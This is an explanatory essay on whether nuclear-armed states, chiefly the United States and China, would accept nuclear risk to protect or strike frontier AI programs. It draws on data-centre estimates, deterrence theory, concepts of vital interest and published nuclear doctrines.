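# Would States Risk Nuclear War over Their AI Programs?

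## What would it mean to risk nuclear war over an AI program?

A frontier AI program consists of the people, chips, data centres, power supply and model files that a state or its companies use to build the most capable AI systems. The debate focuses on the programs of the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Some strategists argue that a government which believes an AI race has one winner will see losing its program as a threat to its survival, and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war to protect that program or stop a rival's. Others answer that a state able to retaliate after any nuclear attack can safely fall behind in AI.

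A government risks nuclear war when it knowingly makes nuclear use more likely, even if it does not intend to start a war. It might do so by bombing a site on a nuclear-armed rival's soil, putting its own missiles on alert, or making a threat that it may later feel bound to carry out. A series of reprisals could then lead to a war that neither side wanted at the start. The question is how much extra danger leaders would accept for the sake of AI, and in what circumstances.

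The racers are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It was written by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Governments did not have to plan for any of this while AGI looked generations away, but continued progress has contributed to forecasts that it could arrive in the near to medium term. CNAS notes that in May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

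### What an AI program is made of

Engineers produce a frontier model in a training run. Tens of thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months together adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights make up the model file. The same sort of chips then run the finished model for its users.

An enemy would find some of these parts much easier to destroy than others. A company can keep copies of its weights at several sites, and its researchers can move to another building. Chips, cooling plant and grid connections stay where they are, in view of satellites. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts first a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing hardware can take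 about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. (These are estimates. Epoch AI reckons that about four in five of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.)

Builders can take an AI data center from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. So a strike on one site would delay a program, but probably not end it if its weights and staff survived. In a race, that delay may be enough to make a strike tempting.

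Private companies own nearly all of the American program. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone holds about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, rent almost all of theirs. Anthropic uses Amazon's site at New Carlisle, and OpenAI uses Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas. Part of the American program will soon be abroad, since OpenAI plans to use a large site in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42.

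Data centers also serve many customers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An attack on one laboratory's next model would also hit its landlord's property, and perhaps machines rented by a hospital or bank in the same building.

China's program has much less hardware. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent overseas. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a big site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. It has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used American AI chip), and its 170 megawatts of capacity cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Its computing capacity is about 7 percent of that of Colossus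 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, which has the most in the world, though New Carlisle has more electrical power.

China's AI developers are privately owned, with growing state investment. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* finds that private companies have dominated in making and deploying models since 2023, while state laboratories and telecoms companies have played a secondary role. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traced the leading developers' shareholdings in August 2026, found that DeepSeek's founder held 81.6 percent of its Chinese company and that government bodies held 18.1 percent of Moonshot's. DeepSeek has since raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, and BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts the state-owned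 share of that money at 27 percent.

This means that a leader in either country would have to treat the loss of a company's buildings as a loss to the nation before considering nuclear risk at all. None of this settles how much control either government has over its companies, and shareholdings are a poor guide to that in China.

### Nuclear arsenals and the words for using them

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has updated for 2026, estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in total at the start of 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles, available for use by armed forces, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

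| State | Deployed on missiles or at bases | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

Most of these governments publish little or nothing about their arsenals, and the New START treaty, which had produced official American and Russian figures, expired in February 2026. China's figure is growing fastest. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the chapter *World nuclear forces* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put it at about 600 a year earlier. The US Department of Defense has predicted that it will reach around 1,000 by 2030. Even then, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China would have about a quarter as many warheads as Russia or the United States has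 now.

Governments care more about how many warheads would survive an attack than about the total. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb the worst first strike and still answer with devastating force. States usually achieve this by hiding weapons on submarines and mobile launchers or by spreading them over many hardened silos. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from their launchers. Kristensen and Korda think the small number it may now have deployed would strengthen its second strike once China pairs them with the early-warning system it is developing.

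Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making its expected losses exceed its expected gains. A secure second strike deters nuclear attack because the attacker would lose its own cities. Whether it also deters lesser actions depends on the nuclear threshold, the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Rivals cannot observe this threshold, so they infer it from the state's forces, past conduct and declaratory policy (its public statements about when it would use nuclear weapons). Governments have reasons to be vague or to bluff about it.

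### Three decisions

People who ask whether states would risk nuclear war over AI often have different situations in mind.

In one case, a government finds that a foreign power has wrecked part of its country's AI program and must decide whether to escalate. It could absorb the loss, sabotage the attacker's program in return, bomb the attacker's data centres, or threaten something worse. Its choice would depend heavily on the method of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss methods ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. A degraded training run can look like an engineering failure, and the victim may be unsure for months whom to blame. A missile strike on a data centre in Indiana would leave no such doubt. It would also be an attack on American territory, whatever the building contained, and could kill people inside. A violent American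 response would therefore be weak evidence that leaders value AI enough to risk nuclear war for it.

A government may also face this risk before any attack, if it believes that a nuclear-armed rival is about to pull decisively ahead in AI and must decide whether to strike the rival's program. Strategists call such a strike preventive because it aims to stop a future shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent. The proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, rests on the expectation that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and that fear of sabotage would deter such a bid. The government that strikes accepts an immediate danger to avoid a loss that its analysts have forecast, and the forecast may be wrong. It must also guess how the victim will respond. If its planners expect the victim to accept the destruction of a data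 centre without retaliating, they will see little risk in striking, and a misjudgment of the rival's threshold for retaliation could lead to war.

The remaining decision belongs to a state that has fallen behind in AI without being attacked. A rival uses its lead to coerce it, for example by demanding that it give up a territorial claim, drop an ally, or open its networks. The weaker state can give way, or it can threaten to use nuclear weapons if the rival persists. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, secure second strikes on both sides make conquest impossible and the balance of other kinds of power much less important, which would leave the weaker state fairly well placed to refuse. But its threat still has to be believable, and a rival will more readily believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for an invasion than for a trade demand.

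A leader might be willing to make nuclear threats to stop a foreign power from dictating the country's government, and still refuse to bomb a laboratory that might one day make such dictation possible, so willingness to do one doesn't necessarily imply willingness to do the other. States' declared nuclear policies mostly indicate how they would respond to an attack. The American and Soviet deliberations of the 1960s over China's nuclear program were about whether to attack, so they give no direct evidence of how a state would respond to losing a data centre.

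### The chain of claims

The argument that AI will make leaders run greater nuclear risks has four steps, and it needs all of them.

1. Leaders believe that the race has one winner: the first state to reach a certain level of AI will gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage over all others. (See "Do American leaders act as if AI leadership were decisive?" and "Does China's leadership treat AI as a matter of regime survival?")
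2. Losing would threaten the survival of the state, or of the group that rules it. These can come apart, since a country may outlive its government. (See "Why might losing an AI race look like a threat to survival?" and, for what counts as a vital interest, one that a state would fight a major war to protect, "What is a vital interest, and can a technology be one?")
3. Nuclear forces do not remove that threat, either because the leader in AI could find and destroy them or because the harm would come by a route that nuclear weapons do not block. (See "Why might a secure nuclear arsenal make falling behind tolerable?", "Could an AI lead take away a rival's ability to retaliate?" and "Do nuclear weapons protect against economic, political and cyber dominance?")
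4. Leaders will therefore accept more nuclear risk to protect their own program or to stop a rival's. (See "Would an attack on AI infrastructure cross declared nuclear thresholds?", "Why did Washington and Moscow not strike China's nuclear program in the 1960s?" and "Which side would accept more nuclear risk?")

The first step depends on what leaders believe, and they may be wrong. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence at a bearable cost. Even if that is right, a government that believes AGI would guarantee dominance could still start a war over it.

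Suppose an action would raise the chance of nuclear war by *p* and lower the chance of losing the race by *q*. If *W* is the harm from the war and *L* is the harm from losing, a leader who weighed the two would act only if *p* × *W* were smaller than *q* × *L*, so the highest added risk of war worth running is *q* × *L* / *W*. For example, suppose a strike would cut the chance of losing by 20 percentage points. A leader who thought losing was as bad as nuclear war would accept an added chance of war of up to 20 percentage points, while one who thought losing was a hundredth as bad would accept up to 0.2 percentage points.

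Belief in a single, permanent winner and fear that defeat would bring down the regime both raise *L*. A trusted nuclear arsenal lowers *L*, unless the arsenal fails to protect against the harm in question, which is why the third step matters so much. The make-up of an AI program mostly affects *q*. If copies of the weights survive a strike and the owner can rebuild within two years, the strike may barely lower the chance of losing, and then even a frightened leader has little reason to run the risk. Real leaders do not calculate like this, and in a crisis they would have only rough guesses for all four numbers.

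## What is a vital interest, and can a technology be one?

No government publishes an estimate of *L*, the harm it expects from losing an AI race. But many governments name the vital interests for which they would fight a major war and might threaten to use nuclear weapons. Those statements are the closest thing to public evidence of what they would risk nuclear war over.

Writers on American policy define a vital interest either by the harm its loss would do or by how the state would respond. *America's Vital Interests in Europe*, a chapter of an American strategy for the continent, ties vital interests to "the survival, safety, and vitality of our nation". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a vital interest something for which the United States must be prepared to fight a major war, and hopes this standard will stop officials from using the term casually.

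The two definitions don't always cover the same interests. The United States fought for years in Vietnam, which the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, describes as a country of little intrinsic value. Defining the term by conduct also makes it useless for prediction. If "vital" just means "worth a war", then arguing that a state will fight over AI because AI is vital only repeats the claim. A useful test needs features that an outsider can check before a war starts.

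### What governments put on their lists

The most careful American ranking of national interests came from the Commission on America's National Interests, a bipartisan group organised by Harvard's Belfer Center, the Nixon Center and RAND. *America's National Interests* (Allison 2000) explains that the commission's members thought television images and passing moods had come to drive foreign policy. They sorted interests into four ranks. A vital interest bears on the country's survival. Losing an "extremely important" interest would damage the United States without threatening its survival. Important interests rank third, and secondary interests, which are desirable but have little direct effect on the country, rank last.

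The commission accepted only five interests as vital, according to the Belfer Center: preventing nuclear, biological and chemical attacks on the United States; preventing a hostile power from dominating Europe or Asia; keeping hostile powers off America's borders and from controlling the seas; preventing the collapse of global systems such as trade and energy supply; and ensuring the survival of allies. The 2000 report ranked keeping a lead in strategic technologies, above all information systems, one level lower, as "extremely important". The commissioners decided that the country could survive without that lead, but they weren't thinking of superintelligence, so their ranking is weak evidence of how they would rank AI today.

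France, by contrast, refuses to publish a list of its vital interests. President de Gaulle deliberately kept the definition ambiguous, according to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026). An enemy who knew exactly where the line was could safely do anything short of it. President Macron kept to this policy in his speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, where he also announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. He said he would "never hesitate" to take the decisions needed to protect those interests, Euronews (2026) reported, but he also holds that nobody can define their scope in advance, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank.

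He did again name France's overseas territories as part of its vital interests, as the French institute Ifri points out. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity* describes the new arrangements with European partners as a way to make the "European dimension" of those interests a reality. However, *More warheads, less transparency* (Barone, 2026) reports that the partners get no say in defining them. Under this formula, a rival could not tell from reading French policy whether a French AI laboratory is a vital interest.

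Chinese officials speak of "core interests". The government listed six in a 2011 white paper on peaceful development, and Feng (2014), in *What Are China’s Core Interests?*, gives them in full:

1. state sovereignty
2. national security
3. territorial integrity
4. national reunification
5. the political system established by the constitution, and overall social stability
6. the basic safeguards for sustainable economic and social development.

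*The Hot Zone* (2011), a commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review, stressed that the white paper did not renounce force to protect the interests it listed. AI is not on the list, but the sixth item is broad enough to include almost any important industry. Defence white papers have used the term in some form since 2002. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Defense White Paper* describes how Chinese media explained the later addition of "developmental interests" to the older interests of security and sovereignty.

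China's National Security Law of 2015 comes closer to treating technology as a core interest. It defines national security as a condition in which the regime, sovereignty, unity, territory, public welfare and sustainable development face relatively little danger, and it requires the state to speed up work on core technologies under China's own control. The law therefore makes technology something China must develop to be secure, but it doesn't commit China to fight for it. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin conclude that what counts as a core interest remains open to question, which is a good reason not to assume that AI is either on the list or off it.

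### Why rivals believe some threats and doubt others

A government can call any interest vital, but its rivals may not believe it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that whether they do depends largely on geography. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. As a "very tentative" approximation, he drew the line at the national border. Rivals believe that a country will defend its homeland even if it never says so, but it has to convince them that it would fight for anywhere else.

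Governments do this by making it hard for themselves to back out. The United States kept about 7,000 soldiers in West Berlin. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling argued that their deaths would have made it impossible for the fighting to end there. West Berlin also had a clear boundary. Schelling warned that when a promise is vague, the opponent will expect the promiser to look for a way out. The Western powers' commitment to Berlin as a whole, by contrast, was ambiguous, and when the Berlin Wall went up they chose to interpret their obligations leniently.

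France is vague only about the outer edge of its vital interests, which clearly include Paris. Schelling's warning therefore applies to French ambiguity only at that edge. An AI lead is an unfamiliar kind of interest, so a claim that it is vital would fall there.

Schelling also thought that a state's rivals help decide what it is committed to. If American officials always treated China as though it were a Soviet California, he argued, they would oblige Moscow to defend it as one. He regarded a commitment as more a prediction than a policy. A published list of commitments can include places a state would not fight for and leave out places it would. In 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter that left out South Korea, but later that year the United States was fighting a major war there.

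Scholars of deterrence usually divide a state's stakes into intrinsic interest (the value of the thing itself), strategic interest (what its loss would do to the state's ability to protect other things) and reputational interest (what others would conclude from a retreat). All three add to *L*. Schelling put great weight on reputation, pointing out that Washington told Moscow it had to react in one place because otherwise Moscow would not believe it would react in another. Jervis (1979), in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, reported that more recent researchers gave more weight to intrinsic interest and thought earlier theory had exaggerated the importance of commitment.

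Jervis later pointed out that the reputational argument works only if observers form a general opinion of a state's resolve and carry it from one dispute to the next, and he found little evidence about whether they do. Scholars still disagree. *Fighting for Credibility* describes sceptics who think an adversary looks only at power and interests in the case at hand, and objects that these sceptics ignore how the adversary learns what those interests are. No state has gone to war over an AI program, so rivals would have to judge a state's resolve mostly by how much the program seemed to matter.

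### Five things to check

The first question is whether the loss would endanger the state's survival, rather than only make it poorer or weaker. Leaders can badly misjudge this. Jervis recounts that before the Second World War, British officials extrapolated from a few First World War raids and overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25. That estimate shaped British policy. The mistake suited several groups, including the Royal Air Force, which owed its existence as a separate service to the belief that strategic bombing would be decisive.

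The next question is whether the state could rebuild, buy or copy what it lost within a tolerable time. If it could, waiting would usually harm it less than war.

Location matters because of the border, and Schelling's point about missiles fits data centres closely. An enemy might dare to attack American missiles on ships at sea but not the same missiles in California. Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese coast, could never become part of California, he wrote, but a weapon can be moved there. So a government can partly choose how well its border protects its equipment. Schelling also noted Secretary of Defense McNamara's suggestion that a general war might be kept mostly to military targets, which implies that a government might react differently to attacks on different parts of even its own territory.

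The speed of a loss matters because a sudden loss forces leaders to decide and usually suggests who caused it, while a slow one gives them a reason to wait at every stage.

Finally, if rivals already expect the state to fight, backing down harms the state more, and they are less likely to test its resolve.

Survival and replaceability mostly determine how large *L* is. Location, speed and expectations have more to do with whether a rival believes it is large. A state could care enormously about something and still fail to deter an attack on it if its rival doesn't believe that it does.

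### Persian Gulf oil and Taiwan's chips

In January 1980, a month after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter told Congress that the United States would regard an attempt by any outside force to gain control of the Persian Gulf region as an assault on its vital interests. He said the country would repel such an assault "by any means necessary, including military force", which left open the use of nuclear weapons without naming them. His reason was that the region held more than two-thirds of the world's exportable oil.

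Gulf oil met the survival and replacement tests fairly well, since the economies of America and its allies depended on it and no other region could have replaced the supply quickly. It failed the location test, so Carter had to create the expectation that America would fight for it. He did this with his declaration, a new rapid deployment force and access to bases near the Gulf.

Later events suggest that Washington cared most about who controlled the oil. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States sent about half a million troops to the region and drove Iraq out. It had not gone to war in 1973, when Arab producers stopped selling it oil. In September 2019, drones and missiles briefly knocked out about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The United States blamed Iran but launched no military strike, and the Saudis restored output within weeks. So American leaders tolerated interruptions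 and fought a seizure that might have become permanent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so this doesn't show that they would have risked nuclear war for oil.

The Carter Doctrine shows that a state can treat a resource outside its borders as vital. A government can station soldiers at an oil field, just as the Western powers stationed them in Berlin, but a lead in AI has no fixed location to guard.

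China and the United States risked war over Taiwan decades before it had a chip industry that mattered to them, so the dispute does not prove that states will risk war over technology. Taiwan's factories now make most of the world's most advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia sells for AI. China claims the island as its territory and lists reunification among its core interests. But TSMC, which owns the most important of these factories, was founded in 1987. The United States had committed itself to defending the island by treaty and congressional resolution in 1955, which Schelling describes as a public ritual meant to impress Beijing and Moscow. In 1958 it faced a crisis over Quemoy, which Taiwan's government held.

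Comparing Taiwan with the Netherlands separates the importance of the technology from that of the territory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it is at least as hard to replace as Taiwan's factories. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China, yet China has never threatened to attack the Netherlands over this. When the United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, China responded with trade measures and money for its own chip industry.

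Taiwan's chip factories may raise the stakes by giving Washington another reason to care about the island, although it has not said whether it would fight for Taiwan. They also give both sides a reason for caution, because a war could wreck the factories and their owners need foreign machines and materials to run them. Because the factories added to a commitment that already existed, they are much weaker evidence that a technology can be a vital interest than a commitment made for the sake of chips alone would be.

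### Four ways to lose an AI program or its lead

The United States would probably respond with force to a missile strike on the data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, even if the building were a car factory, because the missiles would still have hit American territory.

A government might consider an AI program a vital interest because the program is on its soil or because the program is AI. Few people dispute the first reason, but it is about borders. Only the second answers the question of whether states would risk nuclear war over AI, since it means that a government would accept more nuclear risk for a frontier AI program than for an ordinary factory. The most direct test is to imagine a different facility at the same location, or the same program at a different location, and ask whether the government's response would change.

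AI may matter more to the attacker than to the defender. A government that bombed New Carlisle would have decided that stopping American AI was worth the danger, while the United States might respond only because its territory had been attacked. The war would still have begun over AI, even if the United States had never thought of its data centres as special.

A data centre at home might also count as vital because of the services it supports. The strategy text on Europe counts protecting "critical infrastructures from paralyzing attack" as a vital interest. A site that runs the systems of banks and hospitals fits that description better than one training a new model, since the country would notice within hours if the banks stopped working. If a state fought to protect such a site, its reason, too, would have little to do with frontier AI.

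An attack on the site in the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI plans to use would not be an attack on American territory. Schelling thought the United States would almost certainly see an attack on its ships or overseas bases as different from one on bases in California, and those ships and overseas bases, unlike the OpenAI site, belonged to its armed forces. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that favours fewer American commitments abroad, argues that promises to protect a third party lose credibility when its fate is not vital to the protector. The American response to the 2019 strikes on Saudi oil also suggests that Washington might accept the loss of the site, particularly if OpenAI could rebuild.

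This makes foreign sites useful for finding evidence. If an American president declared that the United States would treat an attack on the Emirati site like an attack on Indiana, and sent troops and air defences to back that up, it would be a sign that Washington valued the AI itself. An ordinary promise to defend the Emirates would be much weaker evidence.

If a rival stole the files of a frontier model, the theft would cause no physical damage and the owner would still have its copy. The owner would lose only its exclusive use of the model, which would threaten its survival only if being the sole owner was what kept it safe. Retaliation could not make the model secret again. The closest precedent is the theft of atomic secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. The United States prosecuted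 spies and began a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but it did not attack, although it still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. This is fairly strong evidence against a war over stolen files, though American officials identified Fuchs only around the time of the test, when it was too late to stop the Soviet bomb.

Tolerating one theft could make a government less willing to yield the next time. Jervis notes that the United States was eager to use force to free the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 because it wanted to show that leaving Indochina did not mean it would abandon its other interests.

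The clearest test of whether AI itself is a vital interest is a lead that erodes over years, because nobody attacks anything and only AI is at stake. By most of the criteria, this case is also the least likely to cause a war. Leaders could always decide to wait for the next model. Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviets take California and then attacking when they reached for Texas. He thought the Soviets could fairly complain, because giving up California would have implied that they could have Texas too. A government that let a rival overtake it one model at a time would have a similar problem if it later threatened war over the next one, because its earlier inaction would have suggested that it wouldn't fight.

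But some states have fought to stop their position from eroding. Jervis argues that Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 went to war because they thought the alternative was a drastic decline, while American leaders mistakenly assumed that they were choosing between a tolerable status quo and a risky gain. China is the more worrying case because it entered the Korean War against a nuclear-armed power when it had no nuclear weapons.

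In both cases a specific pressure forced the decision, as an American embargo was running down Japan's oil stocks and an American-led army was advancing towards China's border. Losing an AI lead gradually sets no such deadline, unless leaders believe that the race will have one permanent winner. Then any forecast of when a rival will win looks like a deadline. Strategists may strengthen the belief in a permanent winner by repeating it. If governments come to expect the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict, a government that doesn't sabotage its rival may appear to have backed down. Schelling described the same effect with territory, where each side's expectations helped create the other's commitments.

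## Would an attack on AI infrastructure cross declared nuclear thresholds?

Before attacking a rival's data centres, a government would want to know whether the rival had threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. France does not define the vital interests it would use nuclear weapons to defend, but the United States, Russia and China have each published conditions for nuclear use that outsiders can compare with particular attacks. None of those three countries has named AI programs as something it would use nuclear weapons to protect.

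This kind of wording does not bind a president. One who says he would "consider" nuclear use after a certain attack can still do nothing, and one who has ruled it out can change his mind. So if an attack crosses a declared threshold, the attacker knows only that the victim has reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons.

### The United States

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Its most detailed public statement of when it might use them is in the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, which the Pentagon wrote during President Trump's first term. Under the review, the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. These circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The Pentagon's examples, which it said were not exhaustive, were attacks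 on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, an ally or a partner, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an incoming attack.

A data centre is infrastructure, so an attack on one falls into a category the Pentagon named. But the attack would also have to be "significant" and "strategic". The Pentagon defined neither word and wanted to "retain some ambiguity" about what would bring a nuclear response. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* read the passage as covering a cyberattack that was debilitating or badly damaged the power grid. Either could hurt millions of people within days, while losing a half-trained model would hurt almost nobody at first.

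The Biden administration put more emphasis on deterring nuclear attack, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review Fact Sheet* calls the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons. But it didn't rule out a nuclear response to other attacks. The fact sheet kept the phrases "extreme circumstances" and "vital interests". The full review, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, kept "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter attacks with "strategic effect". The administration also wanted a "very high bar" for nuclear use, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Destroying one data centre would probably not meet that bar, but destroying most of the country's computing capacity in one night might.

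The second Trump administration has decided not to write a posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, explained the decision at a conference in Omaha in August 2026. He said he had no change in declaratory policy to announce and praised officials' 2018 work on it (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026). The 2018 wording is therefore the best guide to current policy, although Colby did not formally readopt it.

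The Pentagon is instead reviewing its secret employment guidance, which tells commanders what kinds of nuclear strike to plan for. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) predicts that the new version will give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. Colby wants options proportionate to American stakes, which in some regional crises are "non-existential".

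His reasoning also applies to AI, though he was not talking about it. A threat to answer an attack on a data centre with a massive nuclear strike is hard to believe, because the response would be out of proportion to the harm. A threat to use one small nuclear weapon against a military target is somewhat easier to believe. Whether having that option would make a war over AI less likely depends on whether it would mostly deter attackers or mostly tempt presidents to use it. Admiral Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, says the aim is to make adversaries more reluctant to use theatre nuclear weapons.

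### Russia

The Russian Federation (2024) published its current doctrine in November 2024 as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, a title that others translate as *Basic Principles*. It contains five conditions that make nuclear use possible:

1. Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking its territory or that of its allies.
2. An adversary uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces or facilities abroad.
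3. An adversary acts against critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".
4. An adversary commits aggression with conventional weapons against Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
5. Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off en masse and crossed its border.

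The third condition matters most for data centres. It refers to "actions" and does not specify a weapon, so hacking or sabotage at a substation could meet it. But the damage has to interfere with Russia's ability to retaliate. An attack on a data centre that only trains commercial models falls outside this condition, whatever the data centre's value to the economy.

The first condition is broad because it specifies neither the warhead nor the target. Read literally, a single conventionally armed ballistic missile fired at a Russian data centre would meet it, but a cruise missile fired at the same building would not. This is probably because radar cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries, so Russia would have to decide how to respond before it landed.

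Russia changed the fourth condition most. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. A government could more easily describe the loss of a national technology program as a critical threat to sovereignty, which the revised version covers, than as a threat to the country's existence. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Still, the condition requires conventional aggression, so it fits a cyber operation poorly and does not cover a rival that only builds better models.

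Russia also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. If Ukraine hit a Russian data centre with American help, Russia could treat the United States as an attacker too.

*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes the revised doctrine mainly as an attempt to scare NATO governments out of supporting Ukraine. The institute agrees that Russia lowered its declared nuclear threshold but sees no greater danger of nuclear use in the current war.

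### China

China is the only one of the three to promise that it will never use nuclear weapons first. The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) repeats that the pledge applies "at any time and under any circumstances" and describes the arsenal's purpose as deterring others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. If China kept this pledge, it would not respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional strike, a cyberattack or sabotage, however much damage the attack did.

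The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls China's policy paper the country's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but finds that it only partly explains why China is expanding its arsenal so quickly. That expansion has revived an old dispute over whether a conventional attack could make China suspend its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

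Doubters cite a 2004 Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, written for the force that operated China's missiles. It discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy threatened conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, large hydroelectric stations, or major cities. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired precision weapons at Chinese territory. In its recent annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon judges that Beijing would probably consider nuclear use if a non-nuclear attack threatened the viability of its nuclear forces or their command, or had effects comparable to a nuclear strike.

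Defenders of the pledge reply that the textbook was about issuing threats, which is different from launching weapons. They add that Zhu said he was giving a personal view and that Beijing has reaffirmed the policy many times since. China's practice of storing its warheads apart from its missiles once supported this reading, because it left China badly placed to strike first. That argument weakens as China deploys more warheads and develops the "rapid response" and "strategic early warning" that the white paper mentions.

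History also gives reason to doubt such pledges. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Warsaw Pact war plans that came to light after the Cold War included early nuclear strikes. China's record is longer and its forces have been much smaller, so the comparison isn't exact.

The dispute is mostly about attacks that endanger China's ability to retaliate. Some Chinese strategists have argued that a conventional strike on China's nuclear forces would amount to a nuclear first strike, so China could retaliate with nuclear weapons without breaking its no-first-use pledge. That argument would not cover an attack on a commercial data centre, but Chinese commanders could mistake one for an attack on nuclear forces. The Huawei site at Horinger is in Inner Mongolia, as is one of China's three new missile silo fields, a few hundred kilometres to the west. Officers watching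 missiles fly towards Inner Mongolia might not know which of the two they were aimed at until the last minutes.

### North Korea and Pakistan

North Korea has the most permissive published rules on nuclear use. Its law of September 2022 allows a nuclear strike if the state judges that a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on its leadership, its nuclear command or its important strategic sites is under way or imminent. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike. A data centre that the leadership considered strategic could count as an important strategic site. But North Korea does not have a frontier AI program, so the law matters here mainly as a model that other states could copy.

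Pakistan has never published a full nuclear doctrine. In 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation that manages its arsenal, told visiting Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its forces, strangled its economy, or destabilised it politically. The last two are unusual because an enemy could inflict either without firing a missile. They are much closer to the harms people fear from a rival with a large AI lead than anything in the American or Russian texts is. But Kidwai left the terms vague, and he had India's army and navy in mind.

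### Four attacks, three doctrines

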